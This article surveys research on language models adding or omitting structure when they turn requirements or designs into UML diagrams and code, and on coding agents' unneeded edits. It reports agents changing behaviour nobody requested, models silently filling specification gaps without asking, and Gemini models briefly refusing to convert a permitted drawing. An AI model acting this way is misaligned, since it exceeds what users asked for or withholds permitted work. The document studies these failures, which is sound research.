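With identical instructions, Claude 3.7 wrote an average of 73 methods per diagram and a Mixtral model wrote 20. Grok 3 ranged from 8 to 72 between runs, so the use cases did not determine the number of methods. The longer lists might contain unsupported methods, the shorter ones might omit necessary methods, or the models might have divided the same actions more or less finely. Rouabhia and Hadjadj recorded whether the comments naming use cases were present, but did not check whether those use cases supported the methods. All nine models produced some methods, including `verifyEmail` and `cancelRequest`, that correspond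 directly to steps in the use cases.

The total of 3,373 methods doesn't show how many the models hallucinated, if any. But because the models made nearly all of their methods public, an unsupported method among them would usually be a real commitment, like renew.

The experiment says more about the structure that the models were supposed to leave alone. The researchers measured its preservation with Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of elements that two sets share by the number that appear in either:

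J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If the original set has 17 relationships and a model omits one, the score is 16/17, or about 94%. If the model keeps all 17 and adds another, the score is 17/18, also about 94%. Additions and omissions lower the score almost equally, so it's impossible to tell from a score below 100% which occurred.

ChatGPT-o3 and the Mixtral model scored exactly 100% for both classes and relationships, which means that neither model changed the given structure in any of its ten diagrams. Claude 3.7 scored 97% for relationships even though it wrote the most methods.

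GPT-4o scored only 40% for relationships. Additions alone could hardly explain this, because the model would have had to invent about 25 relationships in a diagram that started with 17. It also scored exactly 40% for attributes. Both averages would result if GPT-4o had kept all the attributes and relationships in four of its ten diagrams and omitted them all from the other six. The paper mentions only occasional omissions or changes, but omission is a much more likely explanation than addition.

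### Relationships in diagrams drawn from requirements

Researchers usually compare a diagram that a model draws from written requirements with one drawn by an expert. The requirements may support an element that the expert did not draw, so an extra element here is weaker evidence of hallucination than one in a translation of a finished design.

Liang and colleagues, who compared models' and experts' diagrams of three systems in August 2026, examined relationships as well as classes. GPT-4, o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 each drew a parking lot system, an online movie service and the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow once. For the classes with the most connections, the researchers recorded every relationship that differed from the expert's version. Their figures add up to 47 errors:

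- 37 relationships of the wrong type
- 7 missing associations
- 3 redundant associations, all from GPT-4

This method detects additions but penalizes them lightly. A missing association adds 0.4 to a diagram's error score and a redundant one adds 0.1, on the grounds that redundancy mainly affects maintenance.

Some of the wrong relationship types also add structure. In 17 cases, a model drew an association as a composition or an aggregation (a weaker whole-part relationship than composition). A composition commits the program to more than an association does. If the requirements don't call for that extra commitment, it is hallucinated structure, though it would rarely be visible in Java code. In the other 20 cases, a model replaced a composition with a weaker relationship.

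Inheritance varied much more. The next table gives the number of classes that take part in inheritance, either as parents or as children:

| System | Expert | GPT-4 | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking lot | 18 | 0 | 15 | 5 |
| Online movie service | 12 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Stack Overflow | 3 | 7 | 3 | 4 |

In the parking lot and movie systems, every model used less inheritance than the expert, and GPT-4 used none. But for Stack Overflow, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 both used more than the expert and built hierarchies two levels deep, where the expert had one. These comparisons use total counts, so although o1-preview and the expert both used inheritance 3 times for Stack Overflow, they may have used it in different places. With only one diagram per model for each system, chance could also explain much of the variation.

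The models also missed classes. The experts' diagrams contained 47 core classes, meaning those that the requirements mention explicitly. GPT-4 drew 28 of them, DeepSeek-R1 drew 36 and o1-preview drew 44. These counts don't include any extra classes the models drew.

Liang and colleagues then tried to repair the diagrams with further prompts. They asked each model to explain the types of relationship in UML, analyse its own diagram and redraw the connections. The error score for relationships fell by 46% on average. The average repair rate for inheritance was higher, at 69%. A separate procedure raised the average share of core classes found from about 71% to 85%.

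Xiao and colleagues looked for additions separately from their score. They sampled 725 of the 7,250 diagrams drawn by their 29 models and sorted the errors into 20 types. Missing classes and associations occurred in six of the seven model families. "Hallucination", which they define as adding elements beyond the requirements, occurred in four or five. They list "overdesign", such as needlessly turning an attribute into a class, as a separate problem and found it in three models.

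These figures show how many model families had each problem, not how often it occurred, so a family that produced one hallucinated element counts the same as one that produced fifty. The prompt might also have encouraged extra connections, because it told the models to make reasonable use of six kinds of relationship, including inheritance. Even so, omissions were more widespread than additions. In the sample, DeepSeek-R1 and the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models showed none of the 20 types of error.

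### Larger designs

Complexity made faithful translation much harder for ChatGPT-4. Kazai and colleagues measured a diagram's size by adding up its classes, interfaces, associations, enumerations and primitive types (simple kinds of data, such as numbers). They then used a clustering algorithm to divide the 99 diagrams into three groups:

| Elements in the diagram | Diagrams | Matched at first | Matched after two corrections |
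|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 9 | 57 | 47 (82%) | 57 (100%) |
| 10 to 36 | 36 | 19 (53%) | 35 (97%) |
| More than 36 | 6 | 1 (17%) | 1 (17%) |

Part of this decline occurs because a program counts as a match only if every element is right, so a larger diagram gives the model more chances to make an error. If a model gets each element right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all n elements right with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.98, a diagram with 9 elements would match 83% of the time, one with 36 elements 48% of the time and one with 80 elements 20% of the time. The results of the first attempt are close to this pattern, so ChatGPT-4 may have been as accurate per element on large diagrams as on small ones.

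The corrections fixed nearly all of the smaller programs but none of the five large ones that had failed. Six diagrams are too few for a reliable rate, but the researchers found a likely cause of the failures. Failures tended to occur in diagrams with more than 40 associations, whereas the number of classes was not directly connected to failure.

Relationships were also a weak point in the diagrams that Xiao and colleagues studied. Scores fell as the reference diagrams contained more classes, methods and relationships, but the number of attributes made no difference. Extra elements do not affect the score, so the decline reflects missing or inaccurate elements and does not show whether the models also invented more.

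There is little evidence that models add more structure when designs are more complex. In the GPT-4-Vision experiment, the model invented an interface for a diagram with several classes, but a single-class diagram has no other classes to connect. Kazai and colleagues found more errors and more kinds of error with larger diagrams, but did not report how many were additions. In the August 2026 comparison, the excess inheritance appeared in Stack Overflow, the smallest of the three systems, with 13 classes in its expert diagram. The largest system, the parking lot, has 28 classes and had too little inheritance.

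Omissions and altered relationships were the main problem for the models in these experiments, and larger designs made it worse. Most of those models date from 2023 to 2025. Calamo and colleagues obtained nearly perfect test results with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which suggests that newer models may omit much less. If omissions become rare, additions could make up a larger share of the remaining errors even if models add no more than they used to.

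## At which step does the added structure arise, and why?

A finished program doesn't show how an addition got there. A model that writes a superclass like LibraryItem might have misread the design, planned the class while working through the problem, or written `extends` without planning to. Each possibility suggests a different remedy. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can use this reasoning trace to compare the input with the plan and the plan with the output.

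Rahmanian and colleagues made both comparisons in October 2026. They studied the step from written requirements to a class diagram, so the "code" in their results is PlantUML text, like the library design, not a program. Additions that a model makes later, when it turns a diagram into Java, could follow a different pattern.

### From requirements to plan to diagram

Rahmanian and colleagues gave 20 exercises from teaching materials to DeepSeek-R1 and asked only for a class diagram in PlantUML. The reference solutions have between 5 and 11 classes. The model did each exercise at three temperatures (temperature controls how often sampling picks less likely tokens). The resulting 60 traces averaged about 4,800 tokens.

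Two of the researchers read 20 traces together and drew up a list of error types. One author and a master's student then marked the other 40 separately and settled their disagreements by discussion. The researchers left circular reasoning off the list because they could not agree on what counted as an instance.

Their central rule is that every class, relationship, attribute, multiplicity and operation in the model's plan needs a supporting span, a specific passage in the requirements that justifies it. For a relationship, the passage must also justify its kind. "Orders include items" is not enough for a composition, and inheritance needs an explicit statement that one thing is a kind of another. The rule is stricter than asking what an implementation needs. In an exercise about a doctor's office, the requirements mention "new patient information" without saying what it includes. The model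 gave Patient a date of birth, which breaks the rule, although a programmer would have to choose some attributes.

The eleven types of error fall into three groups:

| Where the error arises | Type | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements to reasoning | Unsupported Entity | Introduces a class or interface with no basis in the text |
| | Unsupported Relation | Asserts a relationship, or its kind, direction or multiplicity, with no basis in the text |
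| | Over-specific Detail | Invents attributes, data types, multiplicities or method signatures |
| | Missed Requirement | Leaves out something that the text requires |
| Reasoning to diagram code | Dropped Step | Leaves out an element that it planned |
| | Fabricated Code | Writes an element that it did not plan |
| | Contradiction | Changes a planned multiplicity, direction, type or kind of relationship |
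| | Structural Mismatch | Swaps one construct for another, such as a planned class for a few attributes |
| Within the reasoning | Speculative Branch | Raises possible additions ("maybe", "if needed") without evidence |
| | Goal Drift | Makes a choice for neatness or appearance |
| | Tool Misuse | Proposes UML or PlantUML with the wrong meaning or syntax |

### The movie shop and the factory

The movie-shop exercise, which produced the unsupported classes Supplier and RestockOrder, shows how an addition can start in the reasoning. The requirements specify that the shop orders unavailable movies, but not from whom. This gap led to a question in the reasoning trace about whether the system had to handle reordering from a supplier. The model then supplied its own answer by listing two classes that it might need, one for the supplier and one for the order.

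The factory exercise illustrates Fabricated Code. The model's plan listed five relationships, including one between Worker and Machine, and the diagram code then contained these two lines:

```
Factory "1" -- "*" Machine
Machine "*" -- "*" Worker : operates
```

Rahmanian and colleagues count both relationships as absent from the plan. But the plan did connect workers to the machines they operate, with the two ends reversed, so only the relationship between Factory and Machine is clearly new.

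They also print reasoning in which the model went back and forth over whether to include a Factory class. It noted that the system describes a single factory, considered adding the class in case there were more factories later, and finally left it out for simplicity. If this reasoning comes from the same run, the model rejected the idea and then brought it back as the new relationship when it wrote the diagram.

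The passage also quotes the phrase "a factory has several machines" from the exercise. Rahmanian and colleagues see no explicit evidence for the class or the relationship. But if the model quoted correctly, the relationship has some basis in the requirements, even though it departs from the plan. The second group of errors consists of departures from the model's own plan, which can be wrong.

### Where DeepSeek-R1 made its errors

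Of the errors, 48.2% arose between the reasoning and the diagram code, 30.9% between the requirements and the reasoning, and 20.9% within the reasoning.

Additions to the plan make up at least 20.5% of all errors, more than the 14.0% that the model adds while writing the diagram. The total share of errors at each step does not show this difference because it also includes omissions and changes. At the planning step, Over-specific Detail makes up 15.0% of all errors and Unsupported Relations 5.5%, while Unsupported Entities and Missed Requirements together make up 10.4%. At the diagram step, Contradictions make up 20.0%, Fabricated Code 14.0%, and Dropped Steps and Structural Mismatches together 14.2%.

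Many of the over-specific details are attributes or data types, which are not hallucinated structure. Without that category, unsupported classes and relationships in the plan make up 5.5% to 15.9% of errors, so either step could be the larger source of added structure. The 60 runs averaged about seven errors each, so there was roughly one fabricated element per diagram.

The annotators' agreement was high for both comparisons but only 62% for errors within the reasoning. Judging whether reasoning is sound is harder than checking whether a planned class appears in the diagram, so the 20.9% is the least certain of the three shares.

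To test the pattern further, Rahmanian and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 on 120 other descriptions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet marked suspected errors in these traces, and GPT-4o confirmed or rejected each one. A researcher who separately marked 30 of the traces reached 83% agreement with the two models. The three groups ranked in the same order as before, but the models marked more errors than the human annotators had, and the most common error within the reasoning was Speculative Branch instead of Tool Misuse. The broad ordering therefore looks more reliable than the finer breakdown.

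### A newer model with a different pattern

The researchers also gave the first 20 exercises to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a more recent model, and marked its traces by hand. The step from reasoning to diagram code, which had the largest share of errors for R1, had the smallest for V4-Pro:

| Where the error arises | R1, 60 traces | R1, 120 traces | V4-Pro, 20 traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements to reasoning | 30.9% | 37.0% | 56.7% |
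| Reasoning to diagram code | 48.2% | 41.7% | 5.8% |
| Within the reasoning | 20.9% | 21.3% | 37.5% |

The 5.8% consists of six errors, all multiplicities that V4-Pro reversed while writing the diagram. It fabricated no elements at that step. If six errors are 5.8% of the total, the total is about 104, or five per trace, compared with seven for R1.

V4-Pro was no better at staying within the requirements. Unsupported Relations rose from 5.5% to 20.2% of errors, and from about 0.4 to about 1 per trace. Twenty traces at one temperature are too few to be conclusive, and both models come from the same developer. If other new models behave similarly, most of their additions will be in the plan before they start writing the diagram.

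### Longer requirements, fewer errors

One would expect more complex requirements to produce more errors, but Rahmanian and colleagues found the opposite. They scored the complexity of each exercise from its text:

complexity = (0.4 × sentences + 0.2 × words + 0.2 × unique words + 0.2 × words that are not stop words) / 10

Exercises with higher scores tended to have fewer errors (a rank correlation of −0.325, on a scale from −1 to 1). The correlation was strongest for errors between requirements and reasoning (−0.375) and was not statistically significant for the other two groups of errors.

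The formula mostly measures length, so this does not contradict the evidence that larger diagrams are harder to translate. Rahmanian and colleagues suggest that longer descriptions contain more explicit information, leaving less for the model to infer, though they call this explanation speculative. The counting rule could also contribute, because a longer text has more passages that might justify an element. The 60 runs are three attempts at each of 20 exercises, and correlations of this size would not be statistically significant among 20 independent results.

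The length of the model's reasoning made no consistent difference. Its correlation with the number of errors was almost exactly zero (−0.011).

### Does it help to target one step?

If additions start when a model reads the requirements, telling it to keep to the text should reduce them. Rahmanian and colleagues tried this on 13 other descriptions, each with an expert's reference diagram. They used three models from the Qwen3 family, one of them trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1.

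In the baseline condition, the prompt told the model only that it was a helpful assistant that creates class diagrams. The second condition added rules derived from the error types. The model had to justify every class with a quotation from the requirements, give multiplicities only where the text supported them, avoid speculation, and reread the requirements before finishing. In the third condition, the model also received its own reasoning and diagram afterwards and was told to find any mismatches between them.

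The researchers scored each diagram with F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They calculated it separately for classes, attributes and relationships, and averaged the three:

| Model | Baseline | With rules | With rules and review |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B | 78.8% | 84.0% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.5% | 89.9% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.6% | 86.1% | 86.9% |

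The rules raised F1 by 4.0 percentage points on average. The later review lowered it slightly for two models and raised it slightly for the third. Relationships scored lowest of the three kinds of element for every model in every condition, between 67.5% and 86.2%.

The rules addressed both omissions and additions, and F1 rises when a model makes fewer of either, so the gain does not show how many additions the rules prevented. The baseline prompt was also very short. General modelling advice in a prompt about as long as the one with the rules might have helped too, but the experiment did not include such a prompt.

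Rahmanian and colleagues suggest that a review that makes a diagram agree with its plan does little good if the plan is wrong. That fits the results for V4-Pro, which had almost no mismatches to repair. But they did not count the types of error in the Qwen models' diagrams, so the explanation remains untested.

### What a trace can't show

A trace shows where an error first appears in writing, which may not be where it originated. Rahmanian and colleagues acknowledge that traces may not faithfully represent a model's computation. They cite earlier experiments in which a feature of the prompt influenced a model's answer but did not appear in the model's written explanation.

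A habit called prompt echoing makes it hard to tell why a model adds structure. DeepSeek-R1 often repeated a sentence from the requirements and then made a decision that the sentence did not support. In an exercise about managing projects, it recalled that work products "are created, used, updated, and elaborated" during a project, and concluded that requirements and systems should be parts of the project, connected to it by composition. The text supports some connection, but not the rule that deleting a project deletes its system. The quotation seems to be the reason for the composition, but the model might have favoured composition anyway and quoted the text to justify it.

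To learn about causes, researchers have to change the input and see how the output changes. Such experiments provide evidence about three explanations: the model reproduces patterns it learned from other software, it fails to track how the classes connect, or it fills gaps in the specification without requesting clarification.

### Learned expectations

A model's training data contains many programs and descriptions in which a dog is a kind of animal and a car has an engine. These patterns could override a design that departs from them.

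*Prior Bias in Vision Language Models on UML Diagram Interpretation* (Cheng, Nguyen and Mastropaolo, 2026) tested this with pairs of pictures. In one picture, the arrow between two classes followed common sense, such as Elephant inheriting from Mammal. The other picture had the same names and layout, with the arrow reversed. The models had to answer "true", "false" or "unknown" to a question such as whether Elephant inherits from Mammal. The prompts explained the notation and told the models to disregard what they knew about the names.

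Reversing the arrow lowered the accuracy of eight open models by an average of 33.48 percentage points, from about 69% to 36%. GPT-5.4 Mini fell by 10 points, from 98% to 88%. GPT-5.4 scored about 91% either way.

A model that can't read arrows would also do badly, so Cheng and colleagues added a control in which initials replaced the names (D and A for Dog and Animal). Several of the open models failed this control, so their results provide little evidence about expectations. Four could read the names and did better on the arrows than always answering "true" would have, but their scores still fell by 33 points when the arrow was reversed. Enlarging the pictures did not change the gap. The effect was largest for inheritance and aggregation, at about 51 points each, and smallest for dependency, at 8.

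Adding a third class made the task harder. When both arrows in a chain of three classes pointed opposite to the expected direction, GPT-5.4 Mini scored 65% and GPT-5.4 scored 86%. Even the strongest model in the study lost some accuracy on these diagrams, which are much smaller than most real designs.

The paired pictures differ only in the arrow, so this is good evidence that expectations can distort how a model reads a design. But the models only answered questions, and every picture already contained the relationship the question asked about. So the experiment does not show that expectations make a model add a relationship that is missing from the design.

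An older example comes from actual generation. In *From Image to UML*, Conrardy and Cabot (2024) gave several models hand-drawn class diagrams and asked for PlantUML. One drawing was deliberate nonsense in which Human inherited from Spaceship. In at least one attempt, OpenAI's GPT-4V omitted the inheritance and hallucinated a more sensible relationship, an association from Human to Spaceship labelled "uses". Google's Gemini models sometimes refused to convert the drawing on the grounds that it was not real UML, but complied when told to ignore the meaning. The study used only four drawings, so this case illustrates the problem but doesn't show how often it occurs.

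Some misreadings have causes other than expectations. In *Benchmarking and Evaluating VLMs for Software Architecture Diagram Understanding*, Ouyang, Jahangirova and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models 2,431 questions about 154 software diagrams. The best model answered 70% correctly, and accuracy fell as the diagrams grew. When a question called for a list of elements, nine of the 11 models wrongly included more elements than they wrongly left out. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, averaged 4.1 wrong elements and 1.8 missing ones. A wrong element may be a real one from elsewhere in the diagram, so these figures do not measure invention. But a model that attaches a relationship to the wrong class has, in effect, added one relationship and omitted another before it starts to write code.

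More reasoning did not fix this. Ouyang and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash scored 73% at the low reasoning level and 70% at the high one.

### Losing track of connections

A class diagram is a graph, a set of points joined by lines, and some tasks require following several lines in a row. In the library diagram, finding a member's loans takes one step, and finding the books they have borrowed takes two, from Member to Loan and from Loan to Book. A model that fails to follow this path correctly might instead invent a direct connection between Member and Book.

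Attarwala, Chouchen and colleagues (September 2026) studied this with rules in OCL, the formal notation from the Sudoku experiment. They gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 13 class diagrams in PlantUML and 115 English statements about them, such as "The manager of a department must be an employee of the department". The models had to write each statement as an OCL rule. A program then checked whether each rule was valid for its diagram, accepted an example that satisfied the statement, and rejected one that violated it.

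Accuracy fell as the correct rule required more steps through the diagram:

| Steps | Rules generated | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 360 | 76.9% |
| 1 | 1,080 | 71.9% |
| 2 | 486 | 46.7% |
| 3 | 126 | 6.3% |

Models also did worse on larger diagrams, writing about 75% of rules correctly for diagrams with two or three classes and 38% for those with eight or more. The numbers of classes and associations both predicted failure, but the number of attributes and operations was not a statistically significant predictor.

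Some of the wrong rules relied on invented structure. For a statement about a project's location, one model used an association called `controllingDepartment`, which is not in the diagram. The checking program rejects such a rule because it compares each name with the diagram. In Java, a model could declare a field with that name, and the code would compile.

Outright inventions were fairly rare. With the standard prompt, each model produced 2 to 8 in its 115 rules, compared with 8 to 20 errors in following a path. The two kinds of error differ only slightly, because many path errors also use a connection that does not exist, such as `employee` where the diagram has `manager`.

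Attarwala and colleagues caution that the link with the number of steps is a correlation. Rules with longer paths may also have more complicated logic. They report overall accuracy by the number of steps, so it is unclear whether inventions in particular become more common on longer paths.

Two experiments changed the prompt. The first listed the same classes and associations in a different order. DeepSeek V3.1 wrote 30 correct rules when the classes came first and 85 when the associations did, mainly because many of the rules it wrote with classes first lacked a required opening declaration. The other models varied less, and no order was best for all of them.

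The second experiment, which is more relevant to invention, used a prompt that told the models to reconstruct the diagram as a graph before writing the rule. With this prompt, GPT-5's correct rules rose from 80 to 91, its path errors fell from 11 to 4, and its inventions fell from 5 to 1. These changes would be expected if losing track of connections causes inventions. But Llama 4 Scout's correct rules fell from 71 to 60 and its inventions rose from 3 to 15, so whether the prompt helps depends on the model.

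A simpler possibility is that models pick the element whose name resembles the words in the statement. Most measures of this resemblance did not predict errors, although models did worse when the statement resembled the name of an irrelevant class. Attarwala and colleagues attribute inventions like `controllingDepartment` to learned expectations, so the two explanations overlap in their study.

### Gaps that models fill without asking

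The movie-shop trace suggests a third explanation, that the model filled in something the requirements left open. A human developer could have asked the shop's owner instead.

When a task leaves a detail open, models often choose one interpretation without indicating any doubt. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) describes a short programming problem that asks for the maximum value in a list of mixed types. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number of any kind, but the hidden tests required the largest whole number.

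To measure how common this is, they had three models solve each problem repeatedly and grouped the programs by how they behaved on test inputs. If all k programs behave the same way, the chance that the next one would behave differently is at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ, provided that

k ≥ log(δ) / log(1 − ε)

If 59 results are identical, we can be 95% confident that the chance of a different result is no more than 5%. On a standard set of short Python problems, the models settled on a single wrong behaviour for about 10% of the original tasks. For versions with ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory descriptions, this rose to over 50% in some conditions. Richter and Papadakis conclude that consistent output is no evidence that a model has understood the task.

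Models do not always ask about missing details when they can. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClarifyCodeBench*, deleted one to three necessary details from each of 419 programming problems and let six models ask about them before writing code. The deletions alone made every model much less accurate, because the models often filled the gaps with assumptions that did not match the original. Answers to the right questions recovered most of the loss. More reasoning improved the code but barely helped the models identify what was missing, and they did much worse when a problem had several gaps. Fang and colleagues changed the descriptions but not the solutions, so they could attribute the failures to the missing details.

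Incomplete requests do more harm when a model has to build a whole program. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents incomplete requests for 100 tasks based on paid freelance projects. GPT-5.6 Luna passed all the tests for 6% of the tasks when it could not ask questions, 49% when it could question a simulated client first, and 75% when it had the full requirements from the start. Part of the gain from asking questions arose because the requests left out details such as how to run the program and what output it should produce, and an agent that guesses these wrongly fails even if the rest is right.

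All three studies measured behaviour rather than structure. Li and colleagues let agents choose the internal structure of their code, so an agent could have added any number of classes and still passed. Onagh and Nayebi's finding that more explicit specifications reduced failures from unsupported assumptions also concerns behaviour. *ICAE-Bench* (2026), another test of building software from incomplete requirements, notes that missing requirements can affect a program's architecture and public interfaces, but it gives this as a reason for the study, not as a result.

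The evidence that models fill gaps silently therefore comes from experiments, but the evidence that this gap-filling leads to extra classes comes mainly from traces like the movie shop's.

### Three explanations for one list

The explanations are hard to tell apart, as the `books` list shows. A model might write the list because library programs often give members a list of books. It might write it because it lost track of the first of the two steps from Member to Book. Or it might detect that the design doesn't specify how to look up a member's books, and choose a way without requesting clarification.

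These explanations make different predictions. If learned expectations are responsible, the list should appear less often when the classes have meaningless names such as A, B and C. If the two-step path is the problem, the list should appear about as often as before, because renaming the classes doesn't change the path. If the cause is a gap, adding a sentence that says the program finds a member's books through the loans should remove the list. Cheng and colleagues changed the names, and Fang and colleagues changed the amount of information, but neither team counted additions to a generated program.

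## Do coding agents write more code than the task needs?

Much of the code that language models write today comes from coding agents working in existing repositories. The agent usually starts from an issue (a bug report or feature request) and produces a patch, a set of changes to the project's files. The issue and the existing code make up the specification, but neither lists the classes and methods the patch should contain, so researchers can't use the element-by-element comparison that exposed Notifiable in the library program. They have instead measured how large patches are and how much of a patch they can remove before a test fails.

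### Removing one block at a time

The most detailed evidence comes from *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, the November 2026 study that provided the baseline of developers' changes in an earlier section. In it, Microsoft researchers analysed 7,660 successful runs by 18 models, all working through GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent. Of these runs, 6,728 were on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 Python tasks based on real issues, and 932 were on DeepSWE, which has 113 longer tasks in five programming languages.

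The researchers processed each run in four steps:

1. They replayed the agent's edits on the original files and recorded which edit wrote each line. If the result did not match the submitted patch exactly, they left the run out.
2. They split the patch into blocks. A block is a continuous stretch of changed lines in one file, and a new file counts as a single block.
3. They undid one block and kept the rest of the patch.
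4. They reran the task's tests. If a test failed, the block was needed. They then restored the block and moved on to the next one.

The share of blocks that are needed is the patch's necessity precision:

NP = (1/|U|) × Σ n(u)

Here U is the set of blocks, and n(u) is 1 if the tests fail without block u and 0 if they still pass. The main results cover only blocks of code, not tests, documentation, settings or comments.

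The researchers illustrate the method with a function called `parse_date`. It should return Python's empty value, `None`, when it receives an empty string, but it raises an error instead. An agent submits a patch with four blocks:

| Block | Tests without it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A check on the type of the input | Pass | Unneeded |
| The fix for empty strings | Fail | Needed |
| A new name for a local variable | Pass | Unneeded |
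| A log message for debugging | Pass | Unneeded |

One block in four is needed, so NP = 1/4 = 0.25.

Only 154 of the 3,987 unneeded code blocks in agents' patches on SWE-bench Verified were left over from exploring or debugging, like the log message. Agents wrote 83% of the 3,987 blocks as part of the fix itself and another 11% while revising it. A language model assigned these labels, and a second model agreed with 84% of them.

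Undoing one block at a time can miss added structure. Suppose an agent adds a Notifiable interface to the library in a new file, then adds `implements Notifiable` and a notify method to Member in two separate places. Member does not compile if either the interface or the method is missing, so the procedure would mark both as needed and flag only `implements Notifiable`. Yet deleting all three together would not affect a test of isOverdue.

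### Larger patches, but not much more code

On SWE-bench Verified, the agents' patches were larger than the developers' patches for the same issues, with the median model changing 2.33 times as many lines. Most of the extra lines were tests. The ratio was 1.09 outside test files and 0.86 for code alone. The 2.33 figure somewhat overstates the difference because the benchmark stores developers' tests separately from their fixes, and the comparison counts only the fixes.

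The researchers define "extra edits" as all changes to tests plus all other unneeded blocks. On SWE-bench Verified, 61% of extra edits were tests, 21% code, 13% documentation and 5% comments or formatting. On DeepSWE, where the tasks are to build whole features, 58% were code and 26% were tests.

Many of the added tests were useful. The researchers inserted 1,962 small artificial bugs into code that agents had patched. The agents' tests caught 68% of them, compared with 46% for the existing tests in the same files and 77% for the benchmark's own tests.

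On SWE-bench Verified, the agents' code blocks had an average necessity precision of 0.887, compared with 0.864 for developers. Eleven models left significantly less unneeded code than developers, four showed no significant difference, and three, all versions of Google's Gemini Flash, left more. On DeepSWE, the averages were 0.797 for agents and 0.785 for developers.

The agents' average score of 0.887 means that 11% of the code blocks in a typical patch were unneeded, but this understates the overall share of unneeded code. The average gives each patch equal weight, and a patch with only one code block automatically scores 1 because undoing that block would leave no fix. Pooling the blocks from all patches gives 26% unneeded for agents (3,987 of about 15,190), still slightly below the developers' 33% from the earlier section.

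The amount of unneeded code depended more on the model than on the agent software around it. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved almost the same share of SWE-bench Verified tasks, 80.6% and 81.4%, but Sonnet left 0.34 unneeded code blocks per task and Gemini left 1.23. Running some of the models in other agents, such as Claude Code, changed their necessity precision by less than 0.02.

Models that solved more tasks did not consistently leave less unneeded code. Across the 18 models, the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved had almost no correlation with necessity precision (−0.10). On DeepSWE, the correlation was −0.59, so models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code.

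### A stricter check reverses the result

Unneeded code can still affect what a program does. For 3,559 of the agents' unneeded code blocks, the researchers had a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, write scripts that called the changed code and printed the results. They ran each script on the agent's patch, on the same patch without the block, and on the developer's fix. Removing the block changed the program's behaviour in 89% of cases. For example, removing a block might make the program raise an error on an input it had previously accepted.

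Comparing these results with the developer's fix helps to separate gaps in the tests from unrequested behaviour:

| The developer's fix behaved like | Share of blocks |
|---|---|
| The agent's full patch | 35.5% |
| The agent's patch without the block | 44.6% |
| Neither version consistently | 8.5% |
| Both, because the scripts found no difference | 11.5% |

In more than a third of cases, the agent and the developer had made the same change, but the tests did not detect it. The stricter check counts these blocks as needed. The blocks in the largest group changed behaviour that the developer had left alone, so this group comes closest to a set of unrequested additions.

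The stricter check raised both averages, but it raised the developers' more, and they overtook the agents. A third version of the check counts a block as needed if it changes behaviour in any way:

| A block is needed if | Agents | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| A task test fails without it | 0.887 | 0.864 |
| A test fails, or the block changes behaviour as the developer's fix does | 0.925 | 0.970 |
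| A test fails, or the block changes behaviour at all | 0.978 | 0.970 |

The stricter check favours developers because it uses the developer's fix as the standard. Any block in that fix that changes behaviour matches automatically, while an agent's block has to match the developer's decisions. The third version removes this advantage, and the agents again do slightly better, but it also gives them credit for behaviour that nobody requested.

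Agents leave about as much unneeded code as developers do if the developer's fix is only one acceptable solution to the task, but they add somewhat more if the fix shows what the project's maintainers wanted.

### Unneeded by the tests, or absent from the specification?

Necessity precision measures agreement with tests, and hallucinated structure is a departure from the specification. The two can differ in both directions. Suppose that the library's only tests are those for isOverdue:

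| | Tests fail without it | Tests pass without it |
|---|---|---|
| The specification calls for it | isOverdue | The list `loans` and its getter |
| The specification does not call for it | A class OverduePolicy that does the calculation for isOverdue | `renew` |

The design requires each member to have a list of their loans, but no test of `isOverdue` uses that list, so the procedure would label it unneeded. It would label the invented class `OverduePolicy` needed, because `isOverdue` stops working without it. `OverduePolicy` is still hallucinated structure, since the design has no such class and `Loan` could do the calculation itself. Only `renew` is both unneeded and hallucinated.

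An unneeded code block also may not add any structure. It may be one extra condition in an existing method, and the study did not count how many blocks introduced a class, an interface or a method. Of the unneeded blocks in this analysis, 43% were outside the functions that the developer had changed. The other 57% were inside those functions, where an extra check or branch is more likely than a new class.

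So the 11% is not a rate of hallucinated structure, and it could be higher or lower than that rate. The researchers call it an upper bound on truly excessive code because the tests miss some code that people want. But this bound does not cover invented classes on which the rest of the patch depends. Human reviewers could judge both kinds of case, and the researchers planned such a review but had not carried it out. (Whether maintainers accept agents' patches is a separate matter, which a later section covers.)

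### Removing the unneeded code

An agent working on a real issue does not have the benchmark's tests, so the researchers tried three ways of removing unneeded code without them. They judged the results by the stricter check.

The simplest remedy for unneeded code was to stop the agent as soon as its own tests passed, but this had little effect. In 3,031 patches that agents had continued to edit after that point, stopping early would have reduced the number of code blocks only from 7,419 to 7,269, because most of the unneeded code was already there.

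In a self-audit, the model was given its finished patch and the issue, and had to justify each change or drop it. For a few models, a related model did the audit. In pruning, a program undid each code block in turn and left it out if the agent's own tests and the repository's existing tests still passed.

| | Self-audit | Pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Patches covered | 6,345 | 2,495 |
| Share of removed blocks that were unneeded | 65.7% | 46.3% |
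| Share of unneeded blocks removed | 35.5% | 67.3% |
| Patches that still passed afterwards | 98.2% | 89.1% |

Pruning found nearly twice as much of the unneeded code, but more than half of what it removed was needed. Most of these mistakes involved behaviour that neither set of tests exercised. The 89.1% figure also makes pruning look safer than it was, because the procedure never removed a patch's last code block and so could not alter the 1,468 patches that had only one. All the failures must therefore have come from the other 1,027 patches, about a quarter of which stopped passing.

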